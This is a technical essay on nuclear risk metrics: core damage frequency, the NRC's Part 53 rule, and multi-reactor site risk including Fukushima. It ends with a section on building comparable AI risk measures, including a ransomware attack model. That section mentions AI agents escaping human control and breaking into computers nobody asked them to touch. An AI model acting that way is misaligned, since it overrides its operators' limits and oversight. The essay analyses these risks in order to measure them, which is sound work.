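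For very small reactors, core damage may be easy to define but tell regulators little about the risk to the public. A reactor that produces 10 megawatts of heat has roughly 1/300 of the radioactivity of one that produces 3,000. The CDF surrogate assumes that a core damage accident gives an average person within ten miles a 0.004 chance of dying of cancer. Dividing that by 300 gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, so the health objective for cancer would permit

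2 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.15 accidents per year

or one every seven years. The usual benchmark of 10⁻⁴ is about 1,500 times stricter than that. But nobody would accept a reactor that wrecked its core every seven years, so the health objective is a poor standard for such a plant if it stands alone.

### What Part 53 requires

A 2019 law, the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, directed the NRC to write, by the end of 2027, licensing rules that suit any type of reactor. The NRC announced the rules, 10 CFR Part 53, on March 25, 2026, more than a year early according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). They took effect on April 29 (NRC, 2026). Applicants can instead use the older Parts 50 and 52, which the agency developed mainly for water-cooled reactors.

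Part 53 has separate criteria for two groups of events. For design basis accidents, which designers analyze under fixed, pessimistic assumptions, section 53.210 uses a reference dose of 25 rem (0.25 Sv). Section 53.220 covers the other events in the safety case, from common disturbances to very unlikely accidents. Its text, in the eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, makes two demands:

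- The plant's equipment, staff and programs must be capable and reliable enough to deal with these events, and there must be defense in depth.
- The risk analysis must include "comprehensive risk metrics" that satisfy "associated risk performance objectives". The NRC must find the objectives acceptable, and they must provide an appropriate level of safety.

A metric is the quantity that analysts calculate, and an objective is the value it has to meet. For a water-cooled plant, the metric might be CDF and the objective 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Section 53.220 specifies neither a metric nor a numerical objective, and the applicant proposes both.

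According to the NRC's explanation of the proposed rule, quoted in one comment letter, comprehensive metrics represent the "total, overall risk from the facility". A CDF for the reactor alone would not meet that description if the plant also had a spent fuel pool or tanks of radioactive gas. The NRC nevertheless mentions CDF and LERF as one approach applicants might take.

*Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a commentary by the law firm K&L Gates, says that PSA mostly supplements the older rules but under Part 53 is central to classifying equipment and planning for emergencies. However, the final rule is more flexible than the proposed one. According to the NRC's *Part 53*, applicants may use other systematic risk evaluations instead of a PSA, or combine the two.

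The requirement for defense in depth matters most for the very small reactor with the lenient health objective. Section 53.250 forbids applicants to rely solely on a single engineered feature, human action or program to handle the whole range of events. A designer therefore can't justify a single layer of protection by showing that its failure would harm few people. But inherent characteristics, such as a core that shuts itself down as it heats up, can count toward meeting the requirement if the designer demonstrates them.

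### How the health objectives left the rule

Early staff drafts of Part 53 contained the two quantitative health objectives. The Commission rejected the objectives in a March 2024 memorandum, and the rule the agency proposed that October required comprehensive risk metrics instead. The NRC received 152 submissions on the proposal, containing 915 comments (NRC, 2026).

Michael Keller of Hybrid Power Technologies, a reactor company, called section 53.220 a "back-door" attempt to restore the health objectives and wanted the section deleted. Another writer wanted the objectives in the rule, arguing that health should come before efficiency. Kairos Power, which is developing a salt-cooled reactor with coated-particle fuel, asked the NRC to drop the objectives for any design whose postulated accidents would give a dose of less than 1 rem (10 mSv) at the site boundary.

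The arithmetic supports Kairos. At 5 percent per sievert, 10 mSv adds a cancer risk of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Even if everyone within ten miles received the full boundary dose, the accident would have to happen more often than once every 250 years to exceed the cancer objective. The argument fails only if the dose estimate is badly wrong. The NRC rejected the request because Part 53 doesn't require anyone to use the health objectives.

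The explanation that the agency published with the final rule still describes them as one acceptable way to satisfy section 53.220. The Commission also insisted that meeting a comprehensive metric would not by itself establish "adequate protection", the minimum level of safety that the law requires.

### Candidate measures and the draft guide

The NRC promised in March to publish guidance on metrics and objectives as Regulatory Guide 1.263. The NRC's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a notice dated August 20, announced a draft of the guide, DG-1443. The draft describes approaches the staff would accept for developing metrics and objectives. Comments on the draft were due by September 21. Even a final guide would not bind applicants, who may propose other methods.

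The table lists measures from the March replies and the comment letters, which came before the draft guide.

| Measure | Objective | NRC's position in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risk of early death and of cancer death | 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year | Acceptable |
| Plant-wide tests from the guideline NEI 18-04 | Doses above 1 mSv at the boundary less than once a year, plus both health objectives | Acceptable |
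| CDF and LERF | Existing benchmarks are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year | Possible, but not for every technology |
| One surrogate for all technologies | None proposed | Applicants may propose it |
| Dose from a worst-case accident, for microreactors | None agreed | Applicants may propose it |
| Sum of two weighted doses | None proposed | Applicants may propose it |

The last five rows cover the options that the Nuclear Energy Institute listed in its comments. It suggested the weighted sum as a minimal test that could line up with the health objectives. The analyst calculates one dose, D₁, with the safety-related equipment working, and another, D₂, for the worst credible accident. The NRC's summary appears to contain a misprint in the second weight, which is probably meant to be 10⁻⁴:

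expected dose per year = 1 × D₁ + 10⁻⁴ × D₂

If D₁ is 0.02 mSv and D₂ is 100 mSv, the sum is 0.03 mSv per year. At a cancer risk of 5 percent per sievert, the objective of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year corresponds to 0.04 mSv per year, so this plant would pass. The method needs only two dose calculations and no event trees. Its weakness is that the analyst assumes the frequency of 10⁻⁴, so a plant that had its worst accident ten times as often would get the same score.

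The institute also reported that several developers of microreactors, which produce at most a few tens of megawatts, expect no credible accident to give anyone off the site more than 100 rem (1 Sv). NUREG-1860, the NRC study behind the CDF and LERF calculations, used that dose as the threshold for early death. Such a plant would meet the early-death objective automatically and need a metric only for cancer.

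Two other NRC proposals from 2026 would sort reactors by dose. The National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* describes a separate Part 57, open to reactors with an accident dose of at most 1 rem at the site boundary and no more than 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium. The July proposal to revise the older licensing rules would divide reactors into two tiers, according to whether an unmitigated accident would give a dose above 25 rem at the edge of the exclusion area around the plant.

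Dose tests like these avoid the tiny frequencies that make PSA results hard to check. But applicants under Part 57 could base the dose on the "maximum credible accident", leaving out conditions they consider physically unrealistic. This revives the division into credible and incredible accidents that Farmer wanted to abandon in 1967, and the result depends on which accidents the analysts consider credible. The fuel limit helps because it restricts the possible harm even from an accident they wrongly dismissed.

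### The dispute over what is safe enough

Stein (2022) argued in *Quantitative Health Objectives in a Performance-based Regulation* that the health objectives are not viable in a performance-based rule because the added risk is so low that it tends to be "buried under the noise" of ordinary variation in death rates. Stein was writing for the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports nuclear power.

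Nobody could observe the extra cancer deaths that the objective allows. Among 50,000 neighbors with a yearly cancer death rate of 2 × 10⁻³, about 100 die of cancer each year, and chance alone moves that number up or down by about 10. The objective allows 0.1 more deaths a year. Even if researchers knew the underlying rate exactly, they would need about 40,000 years of records for the extra deaths to reach twice the random variation.

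Compliance therefore can't be checked by counting deaths, but nobody proposes to do that. A PSA calculates the added risk directly from accident frequencies and doses, so variation in other cancers doesn't obscure it. A CDF of 10⁻⁴ can't be observed at a single plant either, so Stein's argument would also apply to CDF. The NRC replies that, under a policy paper it approved in 1999, a performance measure can be a calculated value. Steven Nesbit of LMNT Consulting, who considers the health objectives suitable, still found "performance" a misleading word for a number that nobody measures.

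The complaint that the rule is vague is stronger. Stein made it in comments submitted for another body, the Stakeholder Consensus Working Group, on the proposed rule. The group objected that the NRC referred to "appropriate", "overall" and "acceptable" risk without being clear or consistent about the level it expected. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the nuclear industry, called the requirement subjective and feared that the NRC would find it harder to ensure that new reactors are as safe as existing ones.

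The NRC answered that the terms differ on purpose. "Adequate protection" is the legal minimum for the whole plant, while an "appropriate level of safety" is the standard for the applicant's metric, which is only one part of the case. Applicants still have no target value for the metric. The agency left section 53.220 unchanged.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance wanted the requirement to stay in the rule. White, its research director, argues that a comprehensive metric or surrogate could make a complete regulatory framework for advanced reactors possible. In its comments, the alliance asked the NRC to approve metrics through guidance or reports on particular methods, and to allow qualitative as well as numerical evaluations of safety. The Nuclear Energy Institute preferred to move the whole requirement into guidance. The NRC refused, saying that doing so would remove a foundation of the framework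 and make licensing less predictable.

The NRC defends its approach mainly by pointing to its flexibility. A metric that suits a large water-cooled plant may not suit a microreactor or a molten salt reactor, and a number fixed in the rule would be hard to change. One commenter replied that applicants won't use this freedom, because the existing metrics took years of work and several layers of approval, and that they would fall back on the health objectives even though the Commission had removed them. The NRC disagrees, but its history supports the commenter. Twelve years passed between the safety goals of 1986 and the guide that applied CDF and LERF to individual plants, and the staff never agreed on a definition of a large release. A company paying for a license review has little reason to be the first to test a new metric. A final guide with worked-out measures for molten or coated fuel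 would greatly strengthen the NRC's position.

### Existing plants and the July 2026 proposal

The NRC's use of CDF for existing plants has not changed. These plants hold licenses under the older rules, and the agency's July 2026 revision of those rules is still a proposal. The NRC's summary of the proposal's major provisions includes no new limit on CDF or LERF and no change to the 10⁻⁴ benchmark.

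The revision would, however, give calculated risk a larger role in everyday decisions. Under section 50.59, an owner can alter a plant without asking the NRC first if the change passes several tests. Two of the tests allow no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents already analyzed or in the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions. The proposal would let owners use quantitative risk results to show that a change passes these two tests. Separate new sections would let them propose risk-informed criteria in place of existing prescriptive ones.

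The summary does not name CDF as one of those results, but owners may well want to use it because their models already calculate it. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, NRC reviewers see the calculation before the change goes ahead and weigh it along with safety margins and layers of protection. Under section 50.59, the owner makes the evaluation, so if the owner's model left out fires, for example, the NRC might not find out until an inspection after the change.

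## Sites with several reactors

CDF and LERF each describe a single reactor. Coman and Poghosyan (2018) point out in *IAEA Project*, a paper from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that most nuclear sites have more than one reactor in operation. Before 2011, analysts nearly always assessed each reactor as if it stood alone.

### How the Fukushima accident spread

Fukushima Daiichi had six reactors. On March 11, 2011, Units 1 to 3 were running and Units 4 to 6 were out of service for inspection. An earthquake cut off grid power to the whole site. The emergency diesel generators started, but less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the plant, and only one generator, at Unit 6, could still supply power. Operators used it for Unit 5 as well, and both reactors avoided core damage.

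Units 1 to 4 did not have this help. The crew for Units 1 and 2 worked in one dark control room and used car batteries to power the instruments. At first, workers could use only one of the site's three fire engines to pump water into the reactors.

Unit 1's core was damaged within about four hours. Hydrogen from the core collected in the upper part of the building and exploded the next afternoon. The blast injured workers, damaged hoses for pumping seawater into Unit 1, and wrecked a power cable that crews had just laid to Unit 2. It also knocked a panel out of the wall of Unit 2's building. The opening probably prevented an explosion in that building by letting hydrogen escape later.

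Unit 3's building exploded on March 14. Debris damaged the fire engines and hoses that were ready to supply Unit 2, and Unit 2's core overheated that evening. The next morning hydrogen exploded in Unit 4's building, although its reactor contained no fuel. Investigators concluded that the hydrogen had come from Unit 3, through ducts leading to an exhaust stack that the two units shared. All but about 70 workers left the site for a time that morning, which slowed the work at every unit.

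The explosion at Unit 4 also raised fears for its spent fuel pool, which held more than 1,300 used fuel assemblies, including all the fuel from the reactor's last core. On March 16 the NRC's chairman told Congress that the pool had lost its water, but the fuel was still covered, partly because water had leaked in from the flooded space above the reactor.

The tsunami was a shared cause, which a model can include as an initiating event for all six units. The explosions are harder to model because the course of one accident changed what crews could do about the next. The three cores failed over about three days, so there was time to save the later ones.

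### Two frequencies for one site

Suppose the hypothetical plant has an identical twin next door. Each reactor has a CDF of 10⁻⁵ per year, and 10⁻⁶ of that comes from events that damage both cores. Adding the two CDFs counts those events twice, so the analyst subtracts them once:

At least one damaged core: 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁵ − 10⁻⁶ = 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ per year

Two damaged cores: 10⁻⁶ per year

If the reactors were independent, the chance of both cores being damaged in the same year would be 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, and the chance within the same week would be about 4 × 10⁻¹². Shared causes therefore make double damage at least 10,000 times as likely, although each reactor's CDF is 10⁻⁵ in both cases.

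The site frequency can mislead on its own. If every accident damaged both cores, the frequency of at least one damaged core would fall from 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵ a year, and the site would look safer even though the expected number of damaged cores would still be 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year. A regulator also needs either the frequency of damage to both cores or the chance that an accident at one reactor also involves the other, which is 10 percent in this example.

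With more reactors, the number of cases grows quickly. Six reactors have 63 possible combinations of damaged cores.

### Finding the links between reactors

The NRC's two-reactor project is the most detailed public attempt to quantify these links at an American site. The agency planned to estimate the site's total risk, but Wood and colleagues narrowed the work to accidents that involve both reactors and sometimes the fuel pools.

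The analysts first sorted initiating events by whether they force both reactors to shut down, immediately or eventually. Losses of grid power or service water, earthquakes, high winds and some fires do, but a steam generator tube rupture does not. Grid failures affect both reactors 6.15 × 10⁻³ times a year, half the frequency used for one reactor.

Next they looked for shared equipment and people. The reactors share switchyards, an alternative power source, and the portable pumps and water supplies that crews would use after core damage. The control rooms are separate but connected. The two crews have the same training and procedures. This could spread a mistake, but specialists generally expect it to help.

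Identical parts at both reactors can also fail from the same cause. The single-reactor models already included most of these common-cause groups. The analysts added a group for the steam-driven feedwater pumps, because each reactor has only one such pump and a common-cause group needs at least two.

Cooper and colleagues describe the calculation, which starts from the cut sets for one reactor:

double-damage frequency = f × r × (c + p − cp)

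Here f is the frequency of the cut set at one reactor, and r is the share of its initiating events that affect both reactors. The coupling factor c is the probability that the second reactor suffers the same failure, and p is the probability that the second core is damaged for unrelated reasons.

The Level 1 section includes a cut set in which both diesel breakers stick after a grid failure. For this cut set, f is 4.3 × 10⁻⁶, r is 0.5 and p is about 0.0015. The analysts use 0.2 for c in most common-cause failures. With these values, the result is 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ per year. If c were zero, it would be about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per year, more than 100 times lower.

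The coupling factor therefore almost entirely determines the result, but it is based on little data. The team chose 0.2 as a deliberately high generic value. For very large groups, such as some service water components, it used 1, which assumes that a failure at one reactor always means a failure at the other. Loss of service water contributes a quarter of the project's double-damage frequency, and much of that contribution depends on this assumption.

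Other simplifications could make the result too low. The team reviewed only the cut sets that make up about 95 percent of a single reactor's CDF, so it may have missed combinations that matter little for one reactor but more for two. Wood and colleagues propose checking for this in future work. They also note that some combinations in the release model treat a single water source as enough for both reactors when it might not be. Crews at Fukushima faced this kind of shortage with their fire engines.

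### Earthquakes

Analysts usually assume that in an earthquake, identical components either all fail or all survive. The team applied this assumption across both reactors. The last column of the table gives the double-damage frequency divided by the frequency of the earthquake.

| Peak shaking | Earthquakes per year | Double damage per year | Chance of double damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 g | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.005% |
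| 0.3 to 0.5 g | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.06% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 g | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 g | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 14% |
| 0.9 to 1.1 g | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 47% |
| 1.1 to 1.5 g | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 90% |
| Above 1.5 g | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 94% |

Cooper and colleagues found in preliminary calculations that assuming full correlation did not overstate the result by much. This is clearly true of the strongest earthquakes, which would destroy most of the equipment at both reactors anyway, but it is less clear for those between 0.7 and 0.9 g. In that range, about 18 percent of earthquakes damage the core of any given reactor. If failures were independent, only 3 percent would damage both cores, compared with 14 percent in the model. The true figure is probably closer to 14 percent, because the reactors stand on the same ground.

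### Combining two releases

If each reactor has 16 release categories, there are 136 possible pairs for two reactors, 816 combinations for three, and more than 54,000 for six. Wood and colleagues therefore calculated pairs for only two initiating events, a loss of grid power in bad weather and an earthquake of 1.1 to 1.5 g. They kept six pairs for the loss of power and ten for the earthquake.

Even then, the release frequencies for the earthquake add up to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, which is more than the frequency of the earthquake itself, 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ per year. The earthquake results for one reactor are overstated in the same way.

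Two releases rarely start at the same time, and the harm depends on the time between them. For each pair of accidents, the table gives the average chance that a person living near the site dies, assuming a normal evacuation. The "added" columns give the sum of the chances calculated for the two accidents separately.

| Pair of accidents | Early death, combined | Early death, added | Cancer death, combined | Cancer death, added |
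|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow overpressure at both | 0 | 0 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Tube rupture with open valve at one, slow overpressure at the other | 0 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| Tube rupture with open valve at both | 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |

Two identical releases at the same moment double the dose, which pushes more people past the threshold for early death. The risk is then 16 times the sum of the separate risks, although the analysts consider such simultaneous releases implausible. In the mixed pair, the second accident helps by triggering a general emergency after 3 hours instead of 47, so people have left before the tube rupture releases much radioactive material.

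The cancer risk from two releases is lower than the sum of their separate risks because the authorities keep people off heavily contaminated land. A second release makes more land unusable, but it doesn't double the dose to people who return. Economic costs are usually close to the sum of the separate costs, but can exceed it by up to 30 percent.

For this site, the team concluded that accidents involving both reactors do not raise the frequency of large releases, early or otherwise, because no realistic pair of smaller releases adds up to a large one. Under LERF and LRF, a large release from one reactor therefore counts as the same event as large releases from both.

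### Fuel pools and reactors that are shut down

Used fuel spends years in a pool outside the containment. The two-reactor site has two connected pools, and earthquakes are the only initiating events that matter for both the pools and the reactors. Cooper and colleagues analyzed one case, an earthquake of 1.1 to 1.5 g, in which water sloshes out of the pools and their steel liners may tear. Crews have about 10 hours to start refilling the pools and about 22 hours to start spraying water into the containments. Both jobs need the same portable pumps, tanks and people.

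The pools would need no intervention for days after a weaker earthquake. Radiation from the exposed fuel could keep crews away after a stronger one, so the analysts assumed that the pools would not be refilled. They found no links between the dry storage casks and the rest of the site.

Spent fuel pools can do more damage than the reactors beside them. If some of the fuel has recently come out of a reactor, a radioactive release from the pools costs about $43 billion within 50 miles, compared with about $8 billion for a release from two reactors whose containments fail to seal. If the fuel is older, the figure for the pools drops to $1.7 billion.

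The project covers accidents at both reactors only when both are running, because its shutdown model does not include earthquakes. Each reactor runs for 93 percent of the year, so one or the other could be out of service for up to 14 percent of the year. Half of the reactors at Fukushima were out of service when the accident began.

### What the site studies found

The project's total double-damage frequency is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per year, about a tenth of the 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ that Cooper and colleagues give for one reactor. (The project's summary of hazards, quoted earlier, gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ instead.) If the reactors were independent, the double-damage frequency would be about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ per year. Earthquakes account for 53 percent of double damage, loss of service water for 25 percent, grid losses for 14 percent, wind for 6 percent and fires for 2 percent. The project did not publish a frequency for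 damage to at least one core, but the formula above gives about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ per year.

The next table compares the risks, without the backup equipment added after 2012.

| Source of release | Releases per year | Cancer risk per year, within 10 miles | Cost per year, within 50 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor at power, all hazards | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁸ | $230,000 |
| Fuel pools, all hazards | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $8,400 |
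| Both reactors, grid loss in bad weather | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $1,220 |
| Both reactors, earthquake of 1.1 to 1.5 g | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | $9,630 |
| Both reactors and pools, same earthquake | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | $589 |

The risk from one reactor during shutdown is unsettled. In 2025, Wood and colleagues estimated the release frequency from internal events at 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per year. In 2026, Cooper and colleagues gave 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ per year and did not explain the change.

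The NRC's *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 8)* (2025) describes the consequences of the two double accidents as small compared with the results for one reactor. This wording could mislead, because a double accident usually does more harm than a single one. The *risk* is small because double accidents are rare.

The two double accidents make up only about a sixth of the double-damage frequency. If the rest are similar, double accidents would have a total cancer risk of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ per year, a tenth of the two reactors' risks added together. So the conclusion that they are a minor part of this site's risk seems sound for accidents with shared causes. It has much less support for accidents that spread from one reactor to the other, because the analysts assumed in calculating harm that neither reactor's accident affected the other's and that two accidents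 did not hamper the emergency response. Wood and colleagues warn that the conclusion may not hold for sites with many reactors or more shared safety equipment.

An assessment of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire covered two reactors as early as 1983, although the owners never finished the second one. Later accounts of the study put the frequency of core damage at both reactors at about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year, roughly 14 percent of one reactor's CDF. That share is close to the NRC's estimate, but the similarity only weakly supports either figure because both depend on judgments about shared failures.

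Canadian stations have much stronger links between reactors. At Pickering, Darlington and Bruce, groups of reactors share a vacuum building that draws in steam after an accident. Ontario Power Generation completed a whole-site assessment of Pickering in 2017. South Korea has some of the world's most crowded nuclear sites, and researchers there published a Level 1 assessment of a six-reactor site in 2018. The NRC's review of single-reactor cut sets would be hard to apply at such sites. Wood and colleagues expect both their shortcut and ordinary event trees to become impractical with more than two reactors.

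### International guidance

The IAEA began its first project on multi-unit assessment in 2012. Its *Technical Approach to Probabilistic Safety Assessment for Multiple Reactor Units* starts from an ordinary assessment of one reactor and adds what an assessment of the whole site needs, including site-level risk metrics. A second IAEA report, *Multi-unit Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2023), sets out a method with practical examples. The NRC team based its search for links partly on this work. From 2018 to 2022, specialists from several countries tested their methods against each other, and the results appear in the IAEA's *Probabilistic Safety Assessment Benchmarks of Multi-unit, Multi-reactor Sites* (2024). American engineering societies were still writing a standard in July 2026.

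Guidance exists on how to calculate the risk from a whole site, but there is no agreement on how much risk is acceptable. Gordon and colleagues, reporting for the Nuclear Energy Agency's Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK), write in 2026 that countries have traditionally set safety goals for each reactor because analysts assessed reactors separately. The group sees a need to add up risks across a site and mentions Level 3 metrics as one way to set site goals, but it proposes no common limit.

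### Limits for a reactor or for a site

Britain applies its targets for individual risk of death, and for accidents that kill 100 or more people, to the whole site. South Korea applies its limits on early and cancer deaths to each reactor separately, so the permitted risk to people living nearby grows with each reactor added to the site.

The US NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards concluded that the health objectives apply to the whole site, according to *On The Issue of Integrated Risk*. This makes sense, since a person who lives near six reactors can die from an accident at any of them. The surrogates, however, come from a calculation for one reactor. Before rounding, that calculation would allow five reactors at the CDF benchmark of 10⁻⁴, but two reactors with a LERF of 10⁻⁵ each would exceed the early-death figure of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ by about 20 percent.

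Developers of small modular reactors object to site limits on CDF because their plants may have many small cores. For example, twelve modules that each produce 250 megawatts of heat match the output of one 3,000-megawatt reactor. Suppose the large reactor has a CDF of 10⁻⁵ and each module has a CDF of 10⁻⁶. If the modules fail one at a time, the site's frequency of core damage is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which would exceed a site limit of 10⁻⁵ that the large reactor just meets. Yet each module accident involves a twelfth as much radioactive material, so the expected amount per year is ten times lower than for the large reactor.

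The objection is right about this kind of limit, but a limit per module has a flaw of its own. Suppose half of each module's CDF comes from earthquakes that damage all twelve. Each module still has a CDF of 10⁻⁶. The frequency of at least one damaged core falls to

12 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ + 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year

so the plant now meets the site limit, although its worst accident involves twelve times as much material as before. Neither limit would register the change for the worse.

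NRC staff considered dividing the CDF goal among the modules, which would give each of twelve modules a goal of about 8 × 10⁻⁶. This ignores that an accident in a small core would do less harm. Staff also considered judging accident prevention across the whole plant regardless of reactor size, and considering size only when judging mitigation. For prevention, that option would still count twelve small accidents as heavily as twelve large ones.

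A site limit on the harm itself, or on the frequency of releases of each size, avoids both problems. It accounts for the smaller releases from small cores, and it counts an earthquake that damages all of them as one large accident. But every site would need at least a Level 2 assessment that covers all its reactors together, and the NRC's analysts could complete only part of one for a site with two reactors.

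## What a stand-in measure of risk from AI might look like

CDF suits a single large water-cooled reactor but fits molten salt reactors badly, and a site with several cores needs other measures as well. Some researchers now want a comparable number for artificial intelligence (AI), mainly for the large general-purpose models that write text and software. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own with software tools and the internet. Researchers worry most about large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and agents that escape human control.

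### What makes core damage frequency work

A running reactor can hardly harm many people unless its core is damaged first, because nearly all its radioactivity is in the fuel. AI has no comparable step that most serious harms must pass through. A criminal can use a series of harmless-looking requests to get a model to write fraudulent emails, even though the model is working as designed. An AI agent can break into a computer that nobody asked it to touch. These two cases share no intermediate state that an engineer could define and count. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 specialists, that nuclear engineers can specify and bound the failures they model, whereas general-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings. A stand-in measure for AI would probably have to cover one kind of harm at a time.

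Analysts also calculate a CDF from the recorded failures of individual parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers, but they can't divide a neural network that way. Its behavior may change with each round of training, and it may fail in ways that nobody listed. The safeguards around the model are easier to treat like pumps or valves. Filters that block dangerous requests, controls on which computers an agent can reach, and people who approve its actions are separate parts whose failures developers could record.

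NRC staff could derive the surrogate based on core damage frequency because they had a pessimistic estimate of the chance that someone living near the plant would die of cancer after core damage. The harm is limited because the core contains a fixed amount of radioactive material, which becomes more dilute with distance. Neither limit applies to software. A working attack can hit thousands of computers in any country, or a single patch can stop it everywhere, so the same AI failure could do almost no harm or a great deal.

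A reactor-year is a stable unit because a reactor does much the same thing every year. An agent-hour is less stable, because an agent might spend it summarizing documents or administering a bank's servers. The amount of work an agent does in an hour also depends on its speed. If a new model does the same tasks twice as fast, with the same chance of a harmful mistake on each, it makes twice as many harmful mistakes per hour on average.

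### Risk models that borrow from nuclear engineering

Wisakanto and colleagues keep the outline of a PSA but replace counted failure rates with judgments. Assessors start with the system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and ask how each could contribute to harm, including harm from incompetence. They then trace paths forward from a capability to its effects on society, and backward from a feared outcome to what would make it possible. For unauthorized access to sensitive information, for example, analysts might list the routes an attack could take, and testers would check which ones the system can exploit. The results are bands of likelihood and severity, which a workbook combines into a report card.

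The bands are wide, for example a factor of ten, because there is too little history to justify precise probabilities. If a path to harm has three steps, and assessors can place the probability of each only within a factor of ten, the product could lie anywhere within a factor of 1,000. An estimate this rough may be enough to separate a negligible risk from an alarming one, but not to tell whether a new filter has halved the risk. The method's main strength is that it makes assessors look beyond the few dangers everyone discusses, much as Level 1 analysts have to list the initiating events before they calculate anything.

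Jackson and colleagues describe another approach, a Bayesian network that several of them designed for cyberattacks, in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that feed into it. The inputs include the strength of defenses and attackers' capabilities, and the output is the probability that a threat crosses a threshold that would trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. The method soon becomes unwieldy, because a factor with five yes-or-no influences needs 32 probabilities and one with ten needs 1,024. An ordinary Bayesian network also can't represent loops, such as defenders reacting to an attack and attackers reacting to the new defenses.

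Workshop participants pointed out that models like these cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm, which makes many of their estimates in effect lower bounds. A lower bound can help a developer choose between two safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe. A CDF also omits whatever its analysts overlooked, though they have had fifty years of reactor operation to find some of the gaps.

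### Ransomware as a worked case

The most detailed calculations so far concern cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, built using the procedure from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The first two give the frequency of the initiating event, the probability of success takes the place of an event tree, and the damage corresponds to Level 3.

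One of the models covers ransomware attacks on small firms. Criminals break in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steal files, encrypt the originals and demand money. The analysts first estimate the risk without AI. They start with roughly 200 skilled teams of about ten people each. They assume 40 percent of the teams attack firms of this size, 40 percent of those both steal and encrypt files, and 29 percent of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten teams. The analysts settle on 200 attempts per team each year, based on the time an attack takes and the number of known successes.

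| Step in the attack | Most likely probability of success | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Break in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Find the valuable systems | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collect files | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copy the files out | 85% | 70–90% |
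| Encrypt the originals | 80% | 60–90% |
| Get the victim to pay | 30% | 15–50% |

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The nine technical steps multiply to 0.064, so the model gives

10 × 200 × 0.064 × 0.30 ≈ 38 paid ransoms per year

At $100,000 each, the average payment the scenario assumes, the ransoms come to $3.8 million a year, without counting lost business.

Multiplying the most likely values understates the average, because some ranges extend much further above the most likely value than below it. The number of teams, for instance, could be anywhere from 1 to 40. The analysts therefore draw random values from each expert's ranges many times, as software does for a CDF. The inputs are also less independent than they look. One of the three estimates behind the figure of 200 attempts is calculated from known successes, assuming that 10 percent of attempts succeed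 technically. Using the 6.4 percent from the table instead would raise that estimate from 350 attempts to about 550.

To estimate the effect of AI, the team asked cybersecurity experts how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given problem from a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The benchmarks were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Nine of the 43 experts the team approached took part. They made estimates for the small-firm case, discussed them, and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model play five different experts.

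Small improvements at several steps of an attack multiply together. If AI added ten percentage points to the success rate of each of the four least likely technical steps, the chance of a successful attack would rise by 85 percent. If AI also doubled the number of attempts, paid ransoms would rise from 38 a year to about 142. These changes are hypothetical, but an AI model that helps with one step will often help with the others, just as one earthquake weakens many components at once. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models nevertheless treat their inputs as independent.

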